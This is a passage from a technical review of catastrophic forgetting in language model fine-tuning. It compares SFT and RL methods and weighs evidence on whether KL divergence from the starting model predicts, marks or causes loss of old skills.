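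REINFORCE did worse than GRPO on instruction following. Llama gained 17.8 points, about the same as with GRPO, but its loss of 7.7 points was more than twice as large. Qwen gained 5.7 points, about a third of its gain with GRPO, and lost 2.9. Chen and colleagues describe REINFORCE as similarly resistant to forgetting, which is fair for two of their three tasks.

### How fresh the data must be

The most informative of these ablations changes only when the model generates its training data. Chen and colleagues compared Self-SFT, which caused heavy forgetting, with Iterative-SFT. In Self-SFT, the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. Iterative-SFT uses the same loss but generates new responses at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts). Neither method uses negative examples, advantages or a KL penalty.

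Iterative-SFT trains a model on its own responses, sampled once per epoch. On the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, with either instruction following or general knowledge as the training task, it reached similar or higher accuracy than SFT on a larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. So the data don't have to be perfectly on-policy to limit forgetting. Sampling once per epoch also takes less compute than sampling at every step, as RL does.

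If Self-SFT fails because the model learns the wording of a few samples, the KL can be large. Suppose a correct response is 200 tokens long and the starting model gives each token a probability of 0.8. A policy that has learned to give only that response has a reverse KL of about 45 nats, even though the response came from the starting model. If the starting model succeeded half the time, a policy that gave all of its correct responses in their original proportions would have a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats.

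In Iterative-SFT, new samples reflect what the model has learned so far, and they replace the old samples before the model can learn the exact wording of those. This would explain why the source of the responses matters less than their freshness. But Chen and colleagues don't report KL for Iterative-SFT, so their experiment shows that fresher data reduce forgetting, but not that a smaller KL is the reason.

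### The dispute over advantage estimation

Lai and colleagues originally proposed a different explanation for RL's resistance to forgetting. Chen and colleagues say this explanation was implicit regularisation by a particular advantage estimator, while Shenfeld and colleagues say it was negative examples.

The RL methods that Lai and colleagues tested differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage:

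- GRPO subtracts the average reward for the group of responses and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.
- RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.
- ReMax subtracts the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token.

The results for REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce count against the proposal, because both methods mostly preserved old abilities without such an estimator. There is also a theoretical objection: the quantities that RLOO and ReMax subtract don't depend on the response being scored, so they change the noise in the update but not its average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does change the average update, but only by weighting some prompts more than others.

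One result still favours the proposal. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, ReMax caused a large loss on MMLU-Pro even though it trains on on-policy data. GRPO, which also trains on on-policy data, did not cause such a loss at the same learning rate and KL coefficient. Noise could explain the difference, since ReMax as they define it learns from a single sampled response per prompt and GRPO learns from a group of eight.

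In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Lai and colleagues give a new explanation, which they call selective learning. RL concentrates its updates on prompts that the model can already partly solve. If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. When each response has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, whereas at 50% all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. SFT has no such filter, and its updates are largest on the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

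Selective learning largely results from on-policy sampling. The average policy-gradient update contains the success rate as a factor, so a problem the model never solves contributes nothing, whichever advantage estimator the method uses. But skipping hard problems isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because self-SFT also leaves out the problems the starting model can't solve and still caused heavy forgetting.

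### Old and new peaks

Chen and colleagues offer another account of why on-policy data help, based on the two directions of KL to the target. RL is less likely than SFT to abandon old behaviour, although the two directions would suggest the opposite. SFT's direction, KL(target || π), becomes large if the policy neglects anything the target does often, so SFT encourages the policy to cover everything in the target. A policy can keep RL's direction, KL(π || target), fairly small by concentrating on one part of the target and ignoring the rest.

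To find out why, Chen and colleagues simulated a much simpler learner, whose policy is a probability curve over a single number. The ideal final policy has two bell-shaped peaks. The "old" peak, at −3, represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability. The "new" peak, at 3.5, represents the new task and holds the other 25%. Gain is the increase in the learner's overlap with the new peak, and forgetting is the decrease in its overlap with the old one, where overlap is measured from 0 to 1. The SFT learner trains on samples from the new peak, while the RL learner trains on its own samples.

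A learner with only one peak starts at −3.2, near the old peak, and has to move away from it to learn the new task. When its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak has fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. SFT forgets slightly less because it stretches the single peak across both regions, as the usual reasoning predicts.

When the learner has two peaks, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5, the order reverses and RL forgets less than SFT. RL moves the spare peak to the new task and leaves the other almost unchanged. SFT also takes probability from the old peak, and the overlap with that peak falls by 0.12 for the same gain on the new task. The spare peak still helps SFT a great deal, since the overlap fell by 0.64 with a single peak. SFT needed a learning rate of 0.15 to learn the new task. At 0.01, which was enough for RL, it failed to reach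 the new peak.

RL's advantage depends on how far the spare peak has to move. The distance was 3 in the main simulation, and when Chen and colleagues increased it to between 4 and 6, RL began to cause forgetting too. The filtering argument also implies that distance matters, because a more distant task has a lower initial success rate and a higher minimum KL. Lambert's summary of the two-peak account, that RL leaves prior knowledge intact, holds only when the model starts reasonably close to the new task.

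Chen and colleagues think a policy with several peaks arguably represents a language model better, since a language model can already do many things. But the simulation gives each peak its own position and width, so RL can move one without changing the others. A neural network uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so moving one peak could well disturb the rest. The simulation leaves out this interference, which may be the main cause of forgetting in real models.

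### Mass forgetting and old-component drift

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the setup in the two-peak simulation and distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the model stops giving old responses because the old peak's share of the probability falls to zero. In old-component drift, the old peak keeps some probability but moves away from its correct position.

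Their result on SFT starts with a learner that already has both peaks in exactly the right places. The only thing left to learn is β, the old peak's share (unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient). SFT uses new data only. If the peaks don't overlap, its loss, measured as KL to the target, is

log[ 1/(1 − β) ]

The loss falls from 1.39 at β = 0.75 to 0.29 at β = 0.25, and reaches zero only at β = 0. SFT therefore removes the old peak completely if training continues long enough. This also holds for any two distinct distributions, even if they overlap. Each update shrinks β because the probability that a new example looks as if it came from the old peak is always smaller than β.

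For RL, the target is a mixture that contains both peaks, with the old one holding a share α. Minimising KL(π || target) gives the old peak exactly that share. If the old peak is already in the right place, the only force that can move it comes from samples whose origin is ambiguous. For peaks of equal width, the probability of such a mix-up under the target is at most

½ · √((1 − α)/α) · exp(−δ²/8)

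where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. With α = 0.75, the limit is about 4% when δ is 4 and about one in ten thousand when δ is 8. A similar limit applies to the learner's own two peaks, so drift is tiny when old and new behaviour are very different. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that training converges exponentially fast once the policy is close enough to the target.

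These theorems explain less about on-policy data than the contrast between SFT and RL suggests, because the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour and the SFT data contain none of it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how much this difference matters by mixing old examples into the SFT data, a technique called replay. If 10% of the data are old, the best value of β is exactly 10%, and mass forgetting disappears without on-policy sampling.

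In a real RL run, the KL penalty is the term that would keep old behaviour in the target. But Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting even without a penalty, and in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, removing the penalty changed little. The theorems therefore don't explain the main experimental result. They also treat old and new behaviour as competing responses to a single prompt. A language model can learn to solve mathematics problems without becoming less likely to write its old poems, because it writes the poems in response to different prompts.

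In the same framework, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that on-policy sampling alone isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. They analyse TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. The model learns from its own samples, with exponentially more weight on those with high rewards. If the KL penalty is too weak, all the probability can still move to the peak with the higher reward. They also analyse self-distillation, in which a model learns on-policy from a version of itself that has seen a demonstration. They prove that the old peak survives if the demonstrations have enough influence, although in practice some self-distilled models do forget.

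On-policy sampling also gives little protection to behaviour that has become rare. If old responses have a 1% probability, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none, in which case the update is based only on the new behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest drawing a small share of each batch from old examples and reweighting the samples so that the average update stays the same. With a 5% share, the chance of a batch with no old responses falls to about 2%.

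## Where KL fails to predict or explain forgetting

Several research groups have tested the law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues on their own models and training methods. RL still usually produces a smaller KL and less forgetting than SFT. The law predicts forgetting much less well across runs on different tasks, or between two kinds of SFT.

### Comparing runs across tasks

Chen and colleagues estimated forward KL for 18 training runs on their two smallest models, using 100 evaluation examples each. The table gives KL in nats and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

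| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT loss | SFT KL | SFT loss | GRPO KL | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instruction following | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
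| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the Pearson correlation between KL and loss is 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A straight line in KL therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the quadratic that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models.

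Some of the reversals are large. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, Qwen lost 14.0 points with a KL of only 3.0 nats. After GRPO on the arithmetic puzzles, it lost 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9 nats. Llama's GRPO run on the puzzles reached 70.6 nats, more than any of the eight SFT and Self-SFT runs on the other two training tasks, but its average score on other tasks rose slightly.

The correlation is weak mostly because the tasks are pooled. Calculated from the same table, it is 0.75 for the six instruction-following runs, 0.90 for the six general-knowledge runs and 0.90 for the six puzzle runs. KL values therefore don't transfer between tasks. A developer who set a limit of 3 nats because general-knowledge runs can lose 14 points at that level would have rejected two GRPO puzzle runs that did almost no harm.

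Even within a task, KL mainly separates GRPO from the two kinds of SFT. GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row. Between SFT and Self-SFT, the run with the larger KL lost less in four of the six rows. Leaving out the GRPO runs lowers the overall correlation from 0.52 to 0.37.

Estimation error could explain some of these reversals. If the standard deviation of the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities across responses is about equal to its mean, a KL estimate from 100 examples has a standard error of about 10%. The two Qwen SFT runs on the puzzles differ in KL by only 6%, so their true order could be reversed. An error of this size can't explain the general-knowledge runs, where SFT on a larger model's responses had three times the KL of Self-SFT and a slightly smaller loss.

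### How much response length explains

The puzzle runs have far larger KL values than the others, and one likely reason is that the responses are longer. Luo and colleagues write out the relationship in the proof of their limit on forgetting. For responses of H tokens,

KL over whole responses = H × average KL per token

where the average runs over the partial responses that the earlier model produces.

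Answer lengths would have to differ greatly to explain the whole table, though. Llama's KL is 17 to 26 times as large on the puzzles as on general knowledge, depending on the training method, and a difference in length could perhaps account for that. For Qwen the ratio is 87 under GRPO and about 300 under Self-SFT. If Qwen's answers to the knowledge questions averaged 100 tokens, its puzzle answers would have to average 30,000 for length alone to explain the larger ratio. The puzzle answers could be much shorter if Qwen often answered the knowledge questions in a few words, but training may also have raised the KL per token more on the puzzles. Forward KL grows quickly when a model stops responding in its old way, and a model that used to search through many combinations of numbers may have learned to state one equation.

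Dividing KL by the number of tokens would remove the effect of length, but it may not be the right correction. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting that depends on total KL, because a long response gives the model more chances to go wrong. Per-token KL also hides changes confined to a few tokens. If a model changes one decisive step in a 2,000-token solution, its average KL is tiny even if the change makes every answer wrong.

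### Training on documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal tested the law while teaching instruction-tuned models new facts from raw documents, which provide no reward for RL. One set of documents, KUP, contains 5,000 invented news stories that contradict the models' existing knowledge. The other, BioASQ, contains 3,226 biomedical documents. For each set, they trained models with several methods, measured the average KL per token on the training documents, and correlated it with losses in instruction following and hard mathematics.

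| Model | Documents | Correlation with instruction-following loss | Correlation with mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The correlations are all positive for the news stories and mostly negative for the biomedical documents. But as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, each correlation comes from only six trained models. With six points, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these is. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the change of sign between the two sets of documents could be due to chance.

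The results are still hard to reconcile with a strong law. If the true correlation were 0.9, a sample of six models would very rarely show a correlation as low as −0.5, and this happened twice. The losses in instruction following on the biomedical documents were fairly small, at most 10 points among the fine-tuning methods. Losses this small would weaken a correlation but wouldn't normally make it negative.

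Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by adding a KL penalty to SFT, with a coefficient of 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong. The table averages the losses over instruction following, mathematics and programming, the three skills that declined most. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about the new documents.

| Model | Documents | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty | New facts without penalty (%) | New facts with penalty (%) |
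|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | 16.5 | 12.3 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 10.6 | 11.4 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | KUP | 12.2 | 1.8 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | KUP | 9.2 | 7.1 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | 8.4 | 2.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | 3.3 | 7.1 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | BioASQ | 5.3 | 6.9 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | BioASQ | −1.6 | −0.9 | 88.7 | 85.1 |

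The penalty reduced the average loss in four of the eight cases and increased it in the other four. The most impressive reduction was for Qwen 2.5 3B on the news stories, but the model also learned much less from them. The only clear success was Qwen 2.5 7B, which lost less on both sets of documents and learned about as much as it did without the penalty. A developer couldn't rely on the penalty given these results. It's unclear whether they count against the law, because the scores don't show how much the penalty reduced KL.

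### Which skills a model loses

Padmanabhan and colleagues noticed that the skills with the largest losses were ones the models had gained late in training. The pretrained Llama model scored 15.6% on instruction following, and the instruction-tuned version scored 85.3%. Training on the news stories then lowered that score by 17 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning had changed the score by less than 2 points, and training on the news stories changed it by just over 1.

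They calculated two differences for each of their seven benchmarks:

Gain from post-training = instruction-tuned score − pretrained score

Later loss = instruction-tuned score − score after training on the documents

The correlation between the two across the benchmarks was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.83 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that SFT moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

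These correlations are inflated because the instruction-tuned score appears in both differences. If the three scores for each benchmark were unrelated random numbers with equal spread, the correlation between gain and loss would still average about 0.5, because a benchmark with an unusually high instruction-tuned score would show both a large gain and a large loss. The correlation for Qwen3-8B is close to this chance level. The correlations for the other three models are well above it, and Llama's stays above 0.9 when instruction following, its most extreme benchmark, is excluded.

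On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the pretrained Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% and the instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%. Training the instruction-tuned model on the news stories raised its score to 53.9%, as we would expect if it were returning to its pretrained state. The pretrained model also did better on MMLU-Pro, at 47.4% against 34.7%, but the same training lowered the instruction-tuned model's score further, to 26.9%.

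KL gives one number for a whole run, so it can rank runs by damage but can't predict which skills each will lose. A developer could combine it with the gain from post-training, which ranks the skills but is the same for every run from a given starting model. KL from the starting model also leaves out direction, since a model that drifts back towards its pretrained state can have the same KL as one that drifts somewhere new.

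### A retest that supports the law

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that KL on new-task prompts did predict forgetting, which increased steadily with KL. They trained instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge, then tested them on science questions, questions that require combining several texts, and safety.

The same paper also tests its own training method, trajectory-mixed supervision. The method saves ten checkpoints during an ordinary training run, and each checkpoint writes a response to each prompt. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on these responses by SFT, with the original answers given a quarter of the weight. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, Qwen 2.5 3B started at 80.5%. It scored 42.7% after ordinary SFT, 80.2% after GRPO and 79.2% after trajectory-mixed supervision.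 Trajectory-mixed supervision also had a low KL, close to GRPO's, although it uses the SFT loss.

This trend agrees with the law, and with the evidence that SFT can cause little forgetting when its training responses come from a suitable source. But GRPO and trajectory-mixed supervision have low KL and little forgetting, while ordinary SFT methods have more of both, so the trend is little evidence about whether KL can rank runs within either group.

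For comparisons among SFT methods, Khan and colleagues recommend a different measure, which they call policy-label divergence. It is the KL to the target, KL(labels || π), on held-out prompts, and they approximate it by how improbable the model finds the reference answers. They report that SFT methods with a higher divergence forget more. A single SFT run of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on mathematics shows a weakness of the measure:

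| Training step | Divergence on held-out answers | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 66.9 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 59.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 52.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 49.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 45.2 |

Two thirds of the forgetting occurred in the first 1,000 steps, while the divergence from the labels was falling. That divergence was almost the same at steps 500 and 5,000, but the model lost another 14 points between them. Distance from the labels can reveal overfitting late in a run, but not the forgetting caused by learning the labels. Distance from the starting model avoids this problem because it starts at zero.

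Khan and colleagues also prove that a model's average score changes by at most √(2K), where K is the model's reverse KL from the starting model on the prompts being scored. They offer this bound as the reason KL predicts forgetting. But bounding forgetting this way requires measuring KL on old-task prompts, as does the bound Luo and colleagues prove, and Khan and colleagues' bound is twice as loose as Luo and colleagues'.

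### Less forgetting at a larger KL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez and colleagues report the opposite of the usual pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training the SFT model with a variant of GRPO. The RL model kept more of its old skills than the SFT model, although its forward KL from the starting model was larger. They measured KL on the old tasks, where it ought to be most informative.

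A larger KL can go with less forgetting because KL counts every change in a model's responses, including those that don't affect its score. On an old task, forward KL splits into three parts:

KL(π0 || π) = KL between the two success rates + s · KL among correct answers + (1 − s) · KL among wrong answers

Here s is the starting model's success rate. Only the first part affects the score. If a model's success rate drops from 80% to 40% and nothing else changes, the KL is just 0.33 nats. A model that still succeeds 80% of the time but explains its answers in a different style can have a KL of 20 nats or more.

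Rojas Nunez and colleagues think that circuits, the sets of components a model uses for a task, explain forgetting better than KL does. In the starting model, they found 297 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) that mattered for the science questions. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of these heads, and the RL model's included 68%.

This is a single experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, and RL began where SFT had stopped. The comparison therefore shows that a further stage of RL can accompany better retention, not that RL alone causes less forgetting at a larger KL. The circuits were also identified using pairs of chemistry questions, so the surviving heads are ones the starting model used for the new task, and they are weak evidence about how the model preserves its common sense or programming skills.

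### On-policy training that forgets

On-policy sampling usually keeps a model close to where it started, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues show in *Denser ≠ Better* that it isn't enough. They studied self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the model first writes a response to a problem. A copy of the model, the teacher, also receives extra information such as a correct solution, and calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the response. The model then trains to match these probabilities. The responses are on-policy, as in GRPO, but the model receives a target for every token instead of one reward for the whole response.

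In one experiment, models trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

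Part of the gap may come from different training settings. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SDPO and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, and each SDPO batch had four times as many problems. The higher learning rate could account for much of SDPO's extra forgetting.

They also prove that SDPO's target is further from the starting model than it needs to be. The policy that the teacher's probabilities would produce has a higher reverse KL from the starting model than the closest policy with the same success rate, and the difference is exactly the KL between those two policies. In the four-answer example, the mild run and the switched run are both 90% accurate, and the mild run is the closest policy with that accuracy. A teacher that led the model to the switched run would add 1.40 − 0.37 = 1.03 nats of reverse KL, which is the KL of the switched run from the mild one. With on-policy sampling,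 the model trains on its own partial responses, but the teacher still determines what it should do next, and a teacher that has seen one worked solution may well favour that solution over others that are just as correct.

The paper assumes the link between KL and forgetting, and it measures drift without KL, by comparing the model's weights and the embeddings of its responses before and after training. SDPO changed both more than GRPO did, and the versions that also trained on the teacher's reasoning changed the weights most. This fits the idea that more drift goes with more forgetting, although Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly.

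The single-task experiments are a bigger problem for any account that explains forgetting with a single number. After SDPO training on mathematics alone, scores on the eight benchmarks outside mathematics fell by an average of only 0.9 points. But the logic puzzle score fell from 81.6% to 74.5% and GPQA from 62.9% to 58.7%, while tool use rose from 48.9% to 52.1%. When the training task was tool use, SDPO instead raised the logic score to 86.5%, while GRPO, which usually drifts less, lowered it to 77.4%.

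Wang and colleagues tried to explain the changes in benchmark scores by how similar each benchmark was to the training task, measured by the distance between their embeddings. Scores mostly rose on benchmarks very close to the training task and on those furthest from it, and fell most on those in between. They suggest that a moderately similar task uses enough of the same parts of the model for training to disturb it, but isn't similar enough to benefit. Theories of simpler, linear models predict the same pattern. The evidence comes from only ten benchmarks, though, and the main example is GPQA, which got worse after SDPO on all four training tasks.

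### Mediator, marker or cause

Strictly speaking, KL on the new task can't cause forgetting, because a model's answers to math problems don't affect its answers to history questions. The practical question is whether changing the training to reduce KL on the new task also reduces forgetting.

If KL is a mediator, the data and the algorithm affect forgetting only through how far they move the model's outputs. SFT on another model's solutions would then cause more forgetting than RL only because it moves the outputs further. Once we knew the KL, knowing where the data came from would not help us predict forgetting.

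KL could instead be a marker of training intensity, if a high learning rate or a long run raises KL and separately damages old skills. KL would still help a developer spot runs that had gone too far, but lowering it without reducing training intensity would not protect old skills. In the toy experiment, weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

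The training data could also affect both KL and forgetting directly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical example with a one-layer classifier in which several labels can have the same meaning. Suppose the model can call a good film review either "positive" or "favourable", and every training example says "favourable". SFT has to teach the model to prefer that word as well as to recognise good reviews. The paper proves that learning this preference can move the boundary between good and bad reviews and make the model misclassify reviews it used to get right, even though every training label is correct. Exact policy gradient avoids this problem if the model starts with no preference between the two words, because it then treats them alike. In this example, the change of style raises KL and causes the forgetting, but a different change with the same KL might be harmless.

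*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also emphasises the data. It compares two starting models after SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and finds much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the Qwen SFT model even beat the RL models. The paper attributes the difference between the two students to how well the teacher's style suits each one. The result is also consistent with KL mediating forgetting, since an unfamiliar teacher should pull a model further from its starting point. Another possible explanation is that Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Gemma had a larger set of recently acquired skills to lose.

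### Experiments that could tell them apart

These explanations make different predictions when an experiment holds one factor still and changes another.

| Experiment | If KL is a mediator | If KL only marks training intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Same KL, different data | Equal forgetting | Forgetting can differ |
| Same data and intensity, different KL | Smaller KL, less forgetting | Equal forgetting |
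| KL penalty, with equal learning of the new task | Less forgetting | Little change |

In their toy setting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on different labellings and found about the same forgetting at the same KL. For language models, the table from Chen and colleagues contains two pairs of runs that happen to have similar KL. Qwen's KL on the puzzles was 896.1 nats after Self-SFT and 846.6 after SFT on a larger model's responses, with losses of 19.5 and 29.5 points respectively. Llama's KL on instruction following was 52.4 and 61.1 nats after the same two methods, with losses of 6.9 and 26.2 points. For KL alone to explain the Llama result, forgetting would have to rise by only 5 points as KL went from 2.6 to 52.4 nats, then by 19 points over the next 9 nats. It seems more likely that the source of the responses matters even at a given KL. These are single runs with rough KL estimates,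 so they make it doubtful that KL fully mediates forgetting but don't rule it out.

Changing the learning rate is the easiest way to get a different KL from the same data. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the news stories at a lower rate, it lost an average of 1.8 points across instruction following, mathematics and programming, compared with 16.5 at the higher rate. It still scored 36.3% on the new facts, compared with 40.9%. But a lower rate reduces both training intensity and KL, so either could explain the smaller loss.

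The paper's own method, distillation via split contexts (DiSC), comes closer to a fair test because it changes the objective but keeps the documents. DiSC gives a frozen copy of the starting model the earlier sentences of a document and uses the copy's probabilities for the next sentence as targets. It then trains the model to match those targets without seeing the earlier sentences. At the highest learning rate compared, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 14.9 points and DiSC lowered it by 8.4, while DiSC taught the model more of the new facts. If DiSC also had a smaller KL, the result would support the view that KL mediates forgetting. If its KL was as large as that of ordinary fine-tuning, the result would be evidence that something else about the targets protects old skills.

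In the two-peak model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, replaying old examples during training lowers both KL and forgetting, so it doesn't separate them. Without replay, if the peaks don't overlap, forward KL grows without limit as the old peak disappears. With 10% replay, it settles at about 1.2 nats for an old peak that started with 75% of the probability. To separate the two in a language model, the old examples would have to use different prompts from the new task, so that replay could protect old skills while KL on the new task stayed high.

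The most direct way to test whether limiting KL reduces forgetting is to add a KL penalty, but the published results are hard to interpret. In RL, removing the penalty usually made little difference, though there was often little forgetting to prevent. In SFT, the penalty helped about half the time. A better experiment would train models with several penalty strengths to the same performance on the new task, then plot forgetting against the forward KL each model reached. Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment that measured gold reward instead of forgetting, and found that runs with a penalty lay on the same curve as runs without one. If the same were true of forgetting, developers could limit it by controlling KL.

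After training a model on mathematics with SDPO, Wang and colleagues moved its weights halfway back to their starting values. Its GPQA score recovered from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. When they also kept only the 16 strongest components of the change to each weight matrix, the logic score recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, and the model retained about three quarters of its gain in competition mathematics. The edit didn't change the training data, so how far the weights move clearly affects forgetting. The edit almost certainly reduced KL too, but because it did so by undoing weight changes, the recovery doesn't show that KL is what matters.

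To test whether a large KL is enough to cause forgetting, an experiment could raise KL in a way that ought to be harmless. For example, a GRPO run on general knowledge could also reward the model for opening every answer with a fixed phrase that the starting model almost never uses. If the trained model leaves the phrase out only once in 10,000 answers, forward KL rises by about log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. That is as large as the total KL of the Qwen SFT run on general knowledge, which lost 11.9 points on other tasks. If the model with the phrase still lost almost nothing, a large KL would not be enough to cause forgetting.

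## What a given KL value leaves open about behaviour

A single KL value is compatible with many different changes in behaviour. It sets an exact limit on how much any one behaviour can change, but only on the prompts used to measure the KL.

### The limit on a behaviour's rate

Choose any behaviour that a judge can recognise in a response, such as flattering the user. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that show it, and q the share of the trained model's. Then

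q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ] ≤ KL(π || π0)

The left side is the reverse KL between the two rates. Forward KL obeys the same rule with p and q exchanged on the left. Both rules follow from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing two random quantities in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. Here the processing reduces each response to a yes or a no. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) covers the theorem in a general form.

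The three-part split of KL given earlier for success rates also works for any other behaviour. One part is the KL between the rates at which the two models show the behaviour. The other two parts can't be negative, so the KL between the rates can't exceed the total KL. This limit also holds for averages over a set of prompts, and for a judge who makes random mistakes, as long as the same judge scores both models.

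The table shows the highest rate that a behaviour starting at 0.1% could reach.

| KL (nats) | Highest rate if this is reverse KL | Highest rate if this is forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

Luo and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Mroueh (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, 2024) derive square-root limits on average scores. For rare behaviours, the exact limit from reverse KL is much tighter. At 0.02 nats, Luo and colleagues' formula allows a rise of 10 percentage points, while the exact limit keeps a behaviour that starts at 0.1% from passing 1.2%.

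But reported KL values are usually too large for the limit to be useful. The smallest forward KL among Chen and colleagues' 18 runs was 0.4 nats, which would allow a behaviour to rise from 0.1% to 33% on the measured prompts. A behaviour's rate can also stay the same however large KL becomes.

### Rare behaviours and harmless phrasings

The two directions of KL can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose one training run raises a harmful behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 50%. Another run starts from a model that uses two harmless phrasings equally often, and ends with a model that uses one of them 99% of the time. If nothing else changes, the KL values are:

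| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour, from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| Harmless phrasings, from 50/50 to 99/1 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is more than twice as large for the harmless change as for the harmful one, while reverse KL is four times as large for the harmful change. The figures swap when training removes a behaviour, so a fall from 50% to 0.1% gives 0.69 nats of reverse KL and 2.76 of forward KL. Forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better in the ParityMNIST experiment, but that is no reason to expect it to detect a new disposition better.

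Reverse KL is more sensitive to increases in behaviours that the starting model rarely produced. Raising a behaviour's rate from one in a million to 50% gives a reverse KL of 6.2 nats, while the forward KL is still 0.69. *CARE-RFT* (2026) treats this sensitivity as a drawback of reverse-KL penalties, because such penalties also suppress useful reasoning that was rare in the starting model. In its experiments, the penalty preserved factuality and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but reduced the gains in mathematics.

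### Averages over prompts

A reported KL is usually an average over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. A KL of 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.005 nats to the mean. On the affected prompts, 5 nats of reverse KL is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.1% to 80%. If a developer measures KL on 100 randomly chosen prompts, the sample has a 90% chance of including none of the affected prompts.

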